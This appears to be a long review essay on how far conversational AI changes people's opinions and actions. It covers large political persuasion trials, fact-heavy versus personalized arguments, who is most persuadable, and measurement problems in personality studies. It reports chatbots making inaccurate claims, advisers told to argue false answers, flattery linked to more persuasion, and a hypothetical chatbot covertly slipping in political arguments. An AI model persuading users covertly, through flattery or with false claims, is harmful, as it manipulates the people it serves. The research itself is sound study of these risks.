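About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on giving. In the researchers' political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 after five to ten months. Such fading makes little difference to a fraudster, because the victim has already sent the money.

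### From opinions to costly actions

Hackenburg and colleagues' AI beat professional canvassers at raising money and also at changing political opinions, by about 13 points to 7. But opinion change is not necessarily a good stand-in for action. The researchers cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated. Conversations packed with information were good at changing opinions but less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve.

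The experiment with misleading advertisements fits this, since arousal made people want the products more without clearly changing what they believed. Someone can also be convinced that a charity does good work but keep the £1 because she needs it, while someone who is unconvinced gives to end an awkward conversation. Researchers would therefore count different people as persuaded depending on whether they measured opinions or donations.

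These results are average effects. None of the experiments shows whether the same people yield with and without stakes, because none compares how far one person moves in both conditions. In role-played games such as the "AI-box" games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, some players have persuaded others by text and some have failed, but the players chose to take part and nobody measured their traits.

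A direct test would expose each person to several persuasive messages, some with money at stake and some without, and would include control conditions for both. Several messages are important because a single response is an unreliable measure of a person, as in the Yale test. With only one message of each kind, yielding when money is at stake and yielding when it isn't could look only weakly related even if both depended on exactly the same trait.

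## How far conversational AI moves people, and how evenly

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. It was the first program that people confided in by text. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. But ELIZA didn't argue for anything, and nobody measured whether it changed anyone's mind.

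Large trials of chatbots that do argue a case came almost 60 years later. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that discussing the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Later trials have measured the average effect on political opinions quite precisely. But the same average can come from everybody moving a little or from a few people moving a lot, and there is a small, very persuadable group to protect only in the second case.

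### Two large trials

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues. They then chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Many people took part more than once, so the experiments recorded 76,977 participations by 42,357 people.

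The average chat moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's position. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Most of what remained probably fades too, as it did in the later experiments with professional persuaders.

A companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots during real election campaigns. It randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The American part had more than 2,300 participants, who rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 and then chatted for about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

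Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. On a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, they moved people by roughly 10 to 14 points.

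These effects are large for political persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven recent models with ordinary campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. Single texts written by older models had smaller effects. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, they typically moved readers by 2 to 4 points, about as much as texts by ordinary people.

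| What people did | Average movement on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Read one text by an early model | 2 to 4 |
| Chatted about Trump and Harris | 2 to 4 |
| Read a 200-word text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Chatted about a British political issue (*Science* average) | 9.4 |
| Chatted about a Canadian or Polish candidate | About 10 |
| Chatted with the 2025–26 models that later faced professional persuaders | About 13 |
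| Chatted with the most persuasive versions in the *Science* experiments | 15.9 |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Language models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. But results varied widely between studies, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single text rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

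The finding of a tie therefore applies mostly to older systems used in a less persuasive way. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite competitive debaters (including four world champions) by 4.6.

### Facts and personalization

In the *Science* experiments, the more persuasive chatbots were mostly those that made more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, which included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and drawing out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional factual claim was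 associated with another 0.30 points of movement.

In the most persuasive versions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be why these versions were more persuasive, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both trials, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

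Other experiments support the role of information. In *Just the Facts*, an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories about as well when it simply supplied relevant facts, with no instruction to persuade. It did worse only when the researchers took away its evidence and counterarguments. Another version used half as many words and about a third fewer claims, and was not detectably weaker. The number of claims could still matter. At 0.30 points each, losing about nine claims would reduce the effect by less than 3 points, which the experiment could have missed because similar comparisons in it had margins of error of about 4.

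Hackenburg and colleagues later made an AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, whose replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. That is about 0.17 points per lost claim, so extra claims may matter less when there are already many.

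If facts move most people, a chatbot may gain little by adapting to each person. The *Science* experiments tested several methods of personalization. Researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that also included nine facts about the participant, such as age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

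Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way. The inference is sound for one kind of difference, where different messages work best on different people. Suppose facts move half of all readers by 12 points and stories move them by 4, while the other half respond the opposite way. A chatbot that gives everyone facts moves people by 8 points on average, but one that gives each reader whichever works better moves them by 12. The tiny benefit of personalization suggests that few people differ in this way, or that the models could not work out from what they knew which message suited whom.

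Suppose instead that one reader in ten moves by 80 points whatever the message, and nobody else moves at all. The average is again 8 points, and personalization adds nothing because no message works better than another for anyone. So the result is evidence that people don't need very different arguments, but it doesn't rule out a small group that is easy to persuade with any argument.

### Differences by party, prior opinion, age, education and knowledge

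PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that supporters of both American parties moved in the *Nature* trial, including people with strong party loyalties. Trump supporters moved further than Harris supporters, but the two groups talked to different chatbots, one supporting Harris and the other Trump. The chatbots' arguments may have differed in quality, so the result doesn't show that Republicans are easier to persuade. In the earlier experiments with single texts, Democrats moved more.

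Prior opinion matters more. In the *Science* experiments, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Opponents may be more open to argument, but they also have more room to move. If a chat took everyone a fifth of the way from their current rating to 100, someone who started at 20 would move 16 points and someone who started at 80 would move only 4. The opponent would seem four times as persuadable, even though both had moved the same share of the distance.

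Creating doubt may also be easier than adding conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in views they already held for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could increase it. The single texts by early models are an exception to these findings, since they worked better on people who already somewhat supported the policy.

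The *Science* article does not give separate effects by age or education. However, the researchers reweighted their sample to match the British population in age, sex and education, and the main results hardly changed. This indirectly tests for a large difference between age groups, which should have changed the results, provided that the sample was missing enough people from one of the groups. For example, if people over 60 made up 10% of the sample but 30% of the population, and moved by 20 points while everyone else moved by 8, reweighting would raise the average from 9.2 to 11.6.

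In the most detailed comparison of groups, the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 subgroups by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics. The AI persuaded significantly more than human persuaders in 45 of them, and its lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only prior opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly changed the lead. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew a relatively large amount.

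Comparing the AI's lead over human persuaders across groups can hide differences in how persuadable those groups are. If an AI moves one group by 20 points and another by 8, while people move them by 14 and 2, its lead is 6 points in both. Still, the results are evidence against some large differences. The AI moved people by roughly 13 points overall, and human persuaders moved them by roughly 7. If some group were twice as easy for both AI and humans to persuade, those figures would be 26 and 14, giving the AI a lead of 12 points, but no subgroup had a lead that large.

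Knowledge might also explain why the same kind of chatbot moved Canadians and Poles further than Americans. By late summer 2024, most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump, so they would have learned little from six more minutes of facts. This is plausible, but the countries differ in many other ways.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock reached a similar view before the chatbot trials, arguing in his 2022 book *Persuasion in Parallel* that new information moves different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. Democrats and Republicans can therefore both change their opinions and remain about as far apart as before. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck had already found in 59 randomized experiments that political advertisements have small effects, regardless of who sends or receives them.

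The chatbot trials fit Coppock's claim about direction well but his claim about amounts less well, at least for prior opinion. Both claims are about group averages, though. Democrats and Republicans could each move by 5 points on average even if only a few people in each party moved at all.

### Five points from everyone, or fifty from one in ten

Suppose a chatbot argues for holding the weekly market in the town car park, and residents' support rises by 5 points on average. The average would be the same if every resident moved by 5 points or if one in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Only in the second case is a small group especially vulnerable, with large changes of opinion after one chat.

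More participants won't tell the two towns apart if researchers look only at averages. They need the whole spread of responses, along with a control group, because ratings also change when nobody argues. Suppose that after a chat on another subject, ratings change at random by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two towns would then look like this:

| | Control chat | Everyone moves by 5 | One in ten moves by 50 |
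|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of changes | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| People whose support rises by 25 points or more | 0.6% | 2.3% | 10.5% |

The second town is easy to recognize because its ratings spread out much more after the persuasive chat than after the control chat, and about one person in ten makes a jump that almost nobody makes in the control group. Smaller differences in how far people move are much harder to detect. If half the residents moved by 8 points and half by 2, the standard deviation would be 10.4 instead of 10.

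A wide spread would still not prove that some people are generally easier to persuade. The residents who moved by 50 points might never have thought about car parks, and different people might move that far in a chat about taxes. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the same people kept moving from one conversation to the next. The first three of the 2026 experiments collected roughly this kind of data, from 4,055 people who had 16,088 conversations, or about four each, but the published analysis concentrates on averages.

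The number of people who switch sides can be a misleading measure of how many are very persuadable. Vanguard reports that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, as did about one in 25 in the United States. Even if everyone moved by the same 10 points, only those who started within 10 points of the dividing line would switch.

Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the difference at 16.5 percentage points (margin of error 12.9 to 20.1). If only one opponent in ten were persuadable, the other nine would end up in the same place whoever they talked to, and the difference could not exceed 10 points. So more than one in ten must be persuadable, though many may have had to move only slightly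 to cross the middle of the scale.

This rules out the most extreme concentration of effects among opponents, but the effects could still be very unequal. In the quiz that paid people for correct answers, some seemed to follow Claude much more readily than others. The political trials show that familiar categories such as party poorly predict whose views change most, but people within those categories could still differ a good deal.

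### What a conversation adds to a text

In the *Science* experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive text instead of chatting. A text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. A conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a text by the same model.

Part of the gain may come from length, since nine minutes of chat can contain far more claims than 200 words. Argyle et al. (2025) did not find that interaction with an AI was much more persuasive than a single generic message. In the meta-analysis, conversation seemed to make language models more persuasive only when Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject at once. This is weak evidence, because the calculation estimated six quantities from 12 results. The *Science* experiments were far larger, so they are better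 evidence of whether chatting helps, but not of why it does.

A chat also lets the reader argue back. This should protect her, because people who come up with counterarguments tend to resist persuasion. But *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Tomaino and his co-author told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

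This seems to be because people saw little point in arguing with AI. In pilot studies, they rated it as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. When a friend praises morning runs, you might naturally reply that you can't get out of bed, partly in the hope of changing her mind, but you have less reason to try that with a program.

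Participants' beliefs about their partner were randomly assigned, so those beliefs must have caused the differences in both arguing and persuasion. It is less certain that arguing less changed people's minds, since someone who already finds the other side convincing has less to argue about. However, an experiment on warnings fits Tomaino's explanation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Those who first read that the model was biased against their party pushed back more, and the conversation persuaded them 28% less.

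An AI's arguments can persuade people who don't know they are talking to an AI. AIhub describes an experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was a human expert. Tomaino compared an AI with an ordinary participant, so the two findings don't conflict. People may hesitate to argue with an expert too, though for a different reason.

### Open and hidden persuasion

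Participants in the *Nature* trial knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted (Nature Asia, 2025). How much this knowledge protects people is uncertain. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. It tested this on 60 British policy positions, chosen mostly because chatbots had previously shifted people's views on them a lot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped protect people in two studies with 3,208 participants.

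In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. The effect was about 11 points, and the estimated loss was 1.8 points, with a margin of error running from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. A loss of about 3 points, which would match the 28% reduction that followed the warning about political bias, is well within that range.

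A hidden persuader has to wait for the right subject to come up, even if it is a chatbot that people use every day. Hiding the attempt may therefore not be the better strategy, even if openness makes persuasion less effective. Open persuasion also reaches few people outside paid studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it.

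The effect of AI campaign texts depends heavily on how many people reply. One American firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. This works out to about one conversation for every 86 messages. If each conversation moved a voter by 10 points, the average effect per message would be about 0.12 points. The people who reply may also be unusually interested or willing to talk to a stranger, so the greatest inequality outside the laboratory could be in who has a conversation at all.

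Hidden persuasion could face a similar limit. Suppose an everyday chatbot slipped in arguments against a policy whenever users mentioned the subject, and this moved their opinions by 1 point on average, while a single open conversation would have moved them by about 10.

This gap would make sense if persuasion depends on how much relevant information people get, since an open conversation can stay on the policy throughout. An average shift of 1 point could still include a few users who moved a long way, but at most one in 20 could have moved by 20 points or more, unless others moved in the opposite direction.

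## Personality and persuadability measured in conversations with AI

The large political trials found that familiar categories such as party do little to predict whose views change most. Two studies from 2026 looked for persuadable people more directly, by giving participants personality questionnaires and having each of them talk to an AI several times. One asked participants how much they had changed their minds, and the other checked whether they changed their answers. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about people who enjoy thinking.

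### Four weekly chats in Italy

In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly chats with an AI as part of a project called Talk2AI. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the results. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four models, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and one of three topics: climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person kept the same model and topic for all four chats.

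In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote at least 50 words about their views and then exchanged ten messages with the model. Hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in their arguments and not to let the participant change the subject. The instructions the paper describes gave the model no position to argue for, so these chats were more like a critical discussion than a sales pitch.

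Before each chat, participants rated 24 statements about their trust in language models, their need for cognition and their Big Five traits. After the chat, they used a slider to answer "How much has this conversation changed your opinion on the topic". They used another slider to rate how convinced they were of their initial arguments.

People reported more opinion change if they trusted language models more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition. Trust was the strongest predictor. But convictions seemed stable. Most people who were very convinced of their initial arguments after one chat were still very convinced after the next, and ratings typically shifted by only about 10 points on a 100-point slider from week to week.

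However, participants first rated their conviction after the first chat, so the ratings can't show how much that chat changed it. If it lowered someone's conviction from 90 to 60 and the other three chats did nothing, her ratings would be 60 every week and she would look firmly anchored. The ratings show only that the later chats added little.

Neuroticism is not on the list of traits that went with opinion change. The questionnaire measured it with two statements, one about handling stress calmly and one about getting agitated easily, and the statistical model included it. But the article's main text gives no estimate for it, so its absence from the list doesn't show that it had no effect. The statement about getting agitated comes close to describing emotional volatility, and participants rated it four times. The project has published its data, so other researchers could check whether easily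 agitated people reported more change.

### What the variance figures measure

The title of the Talk2AI article claims that language models can persuade *only* susceptible people. Its statistical model treats each rating of opinion change as a sum:

rating = average + measured factors + the person's own constant + whatever is left

Each person's constant is how much higher or lower her ratings are, week after week, than her measured characteristics would predict. The measured factors account for 17.4% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the personal constants raises this to 55.4%, a gain of 38 percentage points. The remaining 44.6% is unexplained variation from one chat to the next.

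Personality explains less than 17.4%, because that figure also covers age, job, topic, the AI model, how emotional the messages were and how much people wrote. The 38% looks like evidence of a stable persuadability that the questionnaire didn't measure.

Suppose Carla sets the slider to about 70 after every chat and Luca sets it to about 20. The model will attribute most of this difference to their personal constants. Carla may have changed her mind more, or she may mean by 70 what Luca means by 20. The ratings bunched around 0, 50 and 100, which suggests that many people were using the slider's ends and midpoint as landmarks. Graham and Coppock also found, with other messages, that people's reports of whether they have changed their minds can be wrong even about the direction of the change.

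The constant may also be specific to the topic. If Carla discussed math anxiety, which she had never thought about, she might have changed her mind easily every week and yet be immovable on climate change. Each participant discussed only one topic, so the study can't show whether someone is persuadable in general or only on that topic. The Yale group had its students read about five topics for this reason.

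Even perfect measurements of how much people's opinions varied in their response to AI would not show that only some people can be persuaded. If an AI always moved half of its users by 8 points and the other half by 12, stable differences between people would account for all of the variance, although everyone was persuaded. To show that some people can't be persuaded, researchers would have to find that the chats had no effect on people with traits such as low trust or low agreeableness, compared with similar people in a control chat. Talk2AI had no control chat, so it could not show this.

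Carrillo and colleagues also used a machine-learning model, which accounted for 34% of the variance in reported opinion change. That figure may be too high if chats from the same participant appeared in both the training and test data. Age, household size and job would then be enough to identify the participant, and the model could predict their ratings in the test data from their ratings in the training data, without capturing anything about persuasion.

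Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four chats, and 770 of these passed the quality checks. People who dislike talking to an AI were probably more likely to drop out, so the study may provide little evidence about them.

### Questions with a right answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed persuasion directly by having participants answer the same questions before and after talking to an adviser. The 30 two-choice questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth would have the smoother surface. The questions were hard, and people in the first experiment got only 49% right.

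Participants rated their confidence in each answer, discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation; the rest never did.

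The first three experiments had 671 participants, all undergraduates at one American university, and used GPT-4.5 as the AI adviser. In the fourth, 263 adults recruited online talked to either GPT-5 or another participant.

After their conversations, participants in the first three experiments rated 30 statements from the StP-II, the questionnaire designed for research on scam victims. With each additional standard deviation in total score, people were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt an answer they had initially disagreed with. The association was weak and inconsistent within single experiments and became clear only when Jones and colleagues pooled all three.

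Low need for cognition was mainly responsible. People 1 SD lower on that subscale were also 3.9 points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer. With ten subscales, one could easily have looked important by chance. After correction for this, the association with adopting the answer narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.054), but the association with how far people's confidence moved passed it (p = 0.009). A liking for advertising and a lack of forethought had weaker associations, which may well be due to chance.

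This finding calls for caution for two reasons. Participants filled in the questionnaire last, and someone who has just learned that an adviser fooled her four times may be more willing to agree that she avoids hard thinking. People who dislike thinking may also give less stable answers, and on a question with two options, a person who disagrees with the adviser and then switches at random counts as persuaded.

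The experiments already include data that could check this. In about half of the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the answer the participant had already chosen. A persuadable person would keep that answer, whereas someone who switches at random would sometimes abandon it. However, the reported questionnaire analysis used only conversations that began with a disagreement.

Knowing the subject did not detectably protect people from persuasion. People who had studied more physics, logic or probability were a little more accurate and more confident on questions from those fields, but the adviser persuaded them about as often as anyone else. This is weaker evidence about experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". The researchers had also chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, and a little study of the subject may not help much with puzzles designed to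 mislead intuition.

### Traits and circumstances

The experiments also measured how much persuasion depended on the conversation rather than on the person's traits. The table gives the share of people whose final answer was the adviser's.

| Comparison | Share persuaded | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| StP-II score 1 SD above or below average | – | 8 |
| 50% or 90% sure of an answer that was right | 82% or 60% | 22 |
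| 50% or 90% sure of an answer that was wrong | 83% or 77% | 6 |
| AI or human adviser | 83% or 65% | 18 |
| Conversation or a one-line hint | 42% or 17% | 25 |
| Adviser previously always right or always wrong, with feedback | 67% or 21% | 46 |
| Adviser previously always right or always wrong, without feedback | 38% or 48% | −10 |

These figures come from different experiments and questions, so only large differences between the gaps mean much. The size of a gap also depends on which extremes the researchers chose. Few advisers in ordinary life are wrong four times in a row, while a difference of 2 SDs in a trait is quite common. Even so, the questionnaire score mattered much less than most of the circumstances.

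The feedback results come from the third experiment, in which the last conversation was always about a question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among participants who knew that their adviser had been right four times, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those who knew that it had been wrong four times. Participants who got no feedback followed the two advisers at rates that did not differ significantly. For people with the consistently wrong adviser, feedback cut the share misled from 48% to 21%.

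Participants can know that an adviser is bad and follow it anyway. In the first experiment, which used questions people were unsure about, participants with a consistently wrong adviser rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. The adviser still persuaded 61% of them in the last conversation. Stated trust was the best predictor of stated opinion change in Talk2AI, but the adviser experiment gives a reason to doubt that the most trusting participants would also change their minds most if someone measured the change directly.

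The comparison of AI and human advisers includes conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the final conversations, which all began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded about 71% of participants and humans about 49%. The human advisers were ordinary participants, many of whom had to defend an answer they didn't believe and knew little about. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs. The AI was clearly more persuasive after a helpful track record (90%) than after being right half the time (55%), but track record made little difference for human advisers (51% and 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers who were right often explained their answers so badly that participants didn't give them credit for being right.

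Flattery may also make an AI adviser more persuasive. The odds of persuading a participant were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser's first message flattered them, even among people who had opened the conversation in similar ways. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed to be changing their minds.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers, which may have made them give in more easily. The experiments therefore can't show whether the questionnaire would predict this better or worse if wrong answers cost them money.

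### Why need for cognition pointed both ways

People who like to think reported more opinion change in Talk2AI but yielded less to the adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. If both results are real, the most likely reason is that they concern different outcomes. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the Talk2AI slider as a measure of feeling influenced rather than of lasting change. Someone who enjoys thinking may get new ideas from a chat about climate change and say that it changed her opinion a good deal, while remaining as convinced as before of her main argument. The same person may be hard to talk out of a correct answer about probability, because she works through the problem again.

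The quality of the arguments could also be responsible, since people with a high need for cognition are supposed to be more sensitive to it. An adviser defending a false answer will often make an error that a careful reader can find. The models in Talk2AI had no false answer to defend, and their criticisms of participants' reasoning may often have been right. If this explanation is correct, need for cognition should make people harder to persuade when the adviser is wrong, but have little effect, or even make them easier to persuade, when the adviser is right. The data from Jones and colleagues could test this, but the reported analysis controls for whether the adviser's answer was true and doesn't separate the two cases.

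The wording of the questionnaires could also explain why the two studies disagree. Of Talk2AI's six statements about thinking, four were about liking hard problems and two were about avoiding effort, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". The three StP-II statements resemble those two. People who tend to agree with any statement will therefore appear to love thinking on most of the Talk2AI items and to dislike it on the StP-II. If they also tend to push sliders to the right and go along with advisers, the two studies will find opposite associations that have nothing to do with how much people like thinking.

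A habit of agreeing with statements probably doesn't fully explain the StP-II result, since it would also raise scores on most of the other subscales, and few of those were clearly associated with persuasion. It is a more serious concern for Talk2AI, where agreeing raised the score on all the statements about liking hard problems and nearly all of those about trust in AI. Agreeableness and extraversion were each measured with two statements worded in opposite directions, so a habit of agreeing would largely cancel out.

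### How noise hides a trait

A weak association between a questionnaire and persuasion can mean that the trait hardly matters, or that the measurements are poor. When both measures contain random error, the correlation weakens as follows (psychologists call this attenuation):

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the persuasion measure)

Suppose a trait correlates at 0.40 with susceptibility to persuasion. Researchers measure the trait with a good questionnaire, whose reliability is 0.80, and persuasion with a single message, whose reliability is about 0.30, as in the Yale test. They should expect to find

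0.40 × √(0.80 × 0.30) = 0.40 × 0.49 ≈ 0.20

The trait actually accounts for 16% of the differences in susceptibility but seems to account for only 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the association, researchers would need about 47 participants with perfect measures, but need about 200 with these.

Unequal reliability can also distort the ranking of traits. The trust questionnaire in Talk2AI had a reliability of 0.90. The study measured each Big Five trait with only two statements, and the reliability of those measures may have been closer to 0.50. If trust and agreeableness both had a true correlation of 0.40 with susceptibility, a study with one message would show correlations of about 0.21 for trust and 0.15 for agreeableness, only because trust was measured more reliably.

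If about 60% of conversations ended in persuasion, the StP-II result of 3.9 percentage points per SD corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. Correcting it with the same assumed reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.30 gives a true correlation of about 0.16, which would account for less than 3% of the differences between people. If the reliability of a single conversation is only 0.10, like that of the worst Yale-style test, the true correlation would be about 0.28, accounting for 8%. Noise could therefore make the association look much weaker than it is, but the true association is probably still not strong.

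Measurement error has less effect on the 8-point gap in the table. Chance variation in single conversations averages out over hundreds of people, so only errors in the questionnaire shrink the gap. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80, correcting for those errors would raise the gap to about 9 points. High scorers yield slightly more often than low scorers, but it is very hard to predict whether a given person will yield in the next conversation.

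Talk2AI has the opposite problem. If about half of the variance in a single rating reflects stable differences between people, the average of a person's four ratings has a reliability of about 0.8. That is excellent, but the average may just reflect how a person uses a slider.

### Experience with AI and room to move

Other recent studies have looked at people's familiarity with AI. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a DeepSeek-based chatbot. The average attitude rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 7. Attitudes changed less among people with more experience using AI and among those with more trust in science. Among the 556 people who began with an unfavorable view of the risks, attitudes changed more in those who knew more about AI.

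The researchers suggest that experienced users have seen AI make mistakes and become critical, while people who understand AI are more receptive to it as a result. They add that people who trust science may have had less room to change their attitudes. Judging by their figures, this simpler explanation could account for the results on all three characteristics. The table shows how each additional point on a characteristic, measured on a seven-point scale, related to a person's attitude before the chat and to the change afterwards.

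| | Skeptics: attitude before | Skeptics: extra change | Others: attitude before | Others: extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | −0.52 | +0.17 | +0.29 | −0.11 |
| Experience with AI | +0.64 | −0.22 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| Trust in science | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.31 | −0.17 |

Not all of these figures differ clearly from zero, but the signs are opposite in all six pairs. Each characteristic associated with a more favorable attitude at the start was associated with a smaller change. As in the political trials, people who started further away may have had more room to move. The sign for knowledge of AI reverses between the two groups, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Xi and colleagues had no control group that discussed something else, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

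Among the skeptics, knowledge of AI and experience with it were also related to attitudes in opposite directions. As in the experiment on false memories of a robbery, this may only be because the two characteristics overlap so much.

Many studies collect personality data without testing whether personality affects how easily people are persuaded. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), which examined whether people trust warm and personalized AI assistants more, measured the Big Five traits with ten statements and used those traits as control variables. Controlling for the traits can't show whether an assistant influences extraverts more than introverts.

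Combining studies hasn't shown who is more easily persuaded by AI either. Hölbling and colleagues examined why results on AI persuasion vary by comparing models, types of conversation and subject areas, but they didn't compare the people being persuaded. Even between models they found no significant differences, though they had only three to five results for each model family.

### Personalities played by language models

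Experiments in which one language model persuades another that plays an anxious or agreeable person cost less than recruiting hundreds of people, but their results can mislead. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) show why in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* They studied whether linear probes, simple programs that classify text from a language model's internal activity, can track persuasion as a conversation unfolds. To train the probes, they had GPT-4o write dialogues between persuaders and people with various personalities.

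They then applied the probes to conversations in which one real person asked another to donate to a charity. High neuroticism and low agreeableness scores identified many of the people who refused, which could suggest that neurotic people are hard to persuade.

However, the probe's neuroticism score changed during the conversation. In one example it was highest when the person explained why she did not want to donate, and in another it fell to the lowest possible value when the person agreed. A personality trait would not change that quickly, so the probe had probably learned to recognize a tense or argumentative tone, which is common in refusals whatever the person's temperament. If so, the high scores result from refusing and don't show that neuroticism causes it. Also, GPT-4.1 wrote some of the refusals, because most people in the original conversations had been persuaded and the researchers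 wanted more examples of failed persuasion.

The problem is more basic when both sides of a conversation are simulated. A language model playing a neurotic customer produces text that its training data and instructions associate with neurotic people. If stories and advice columns tend to portray nervous people as gullible, the simulated customer will probably give in. A thousand such conversations would measure that stereotype precisely but provide no evidence about whether it is true. The simulated customer also has no belief from before the conversation and no money to lose.

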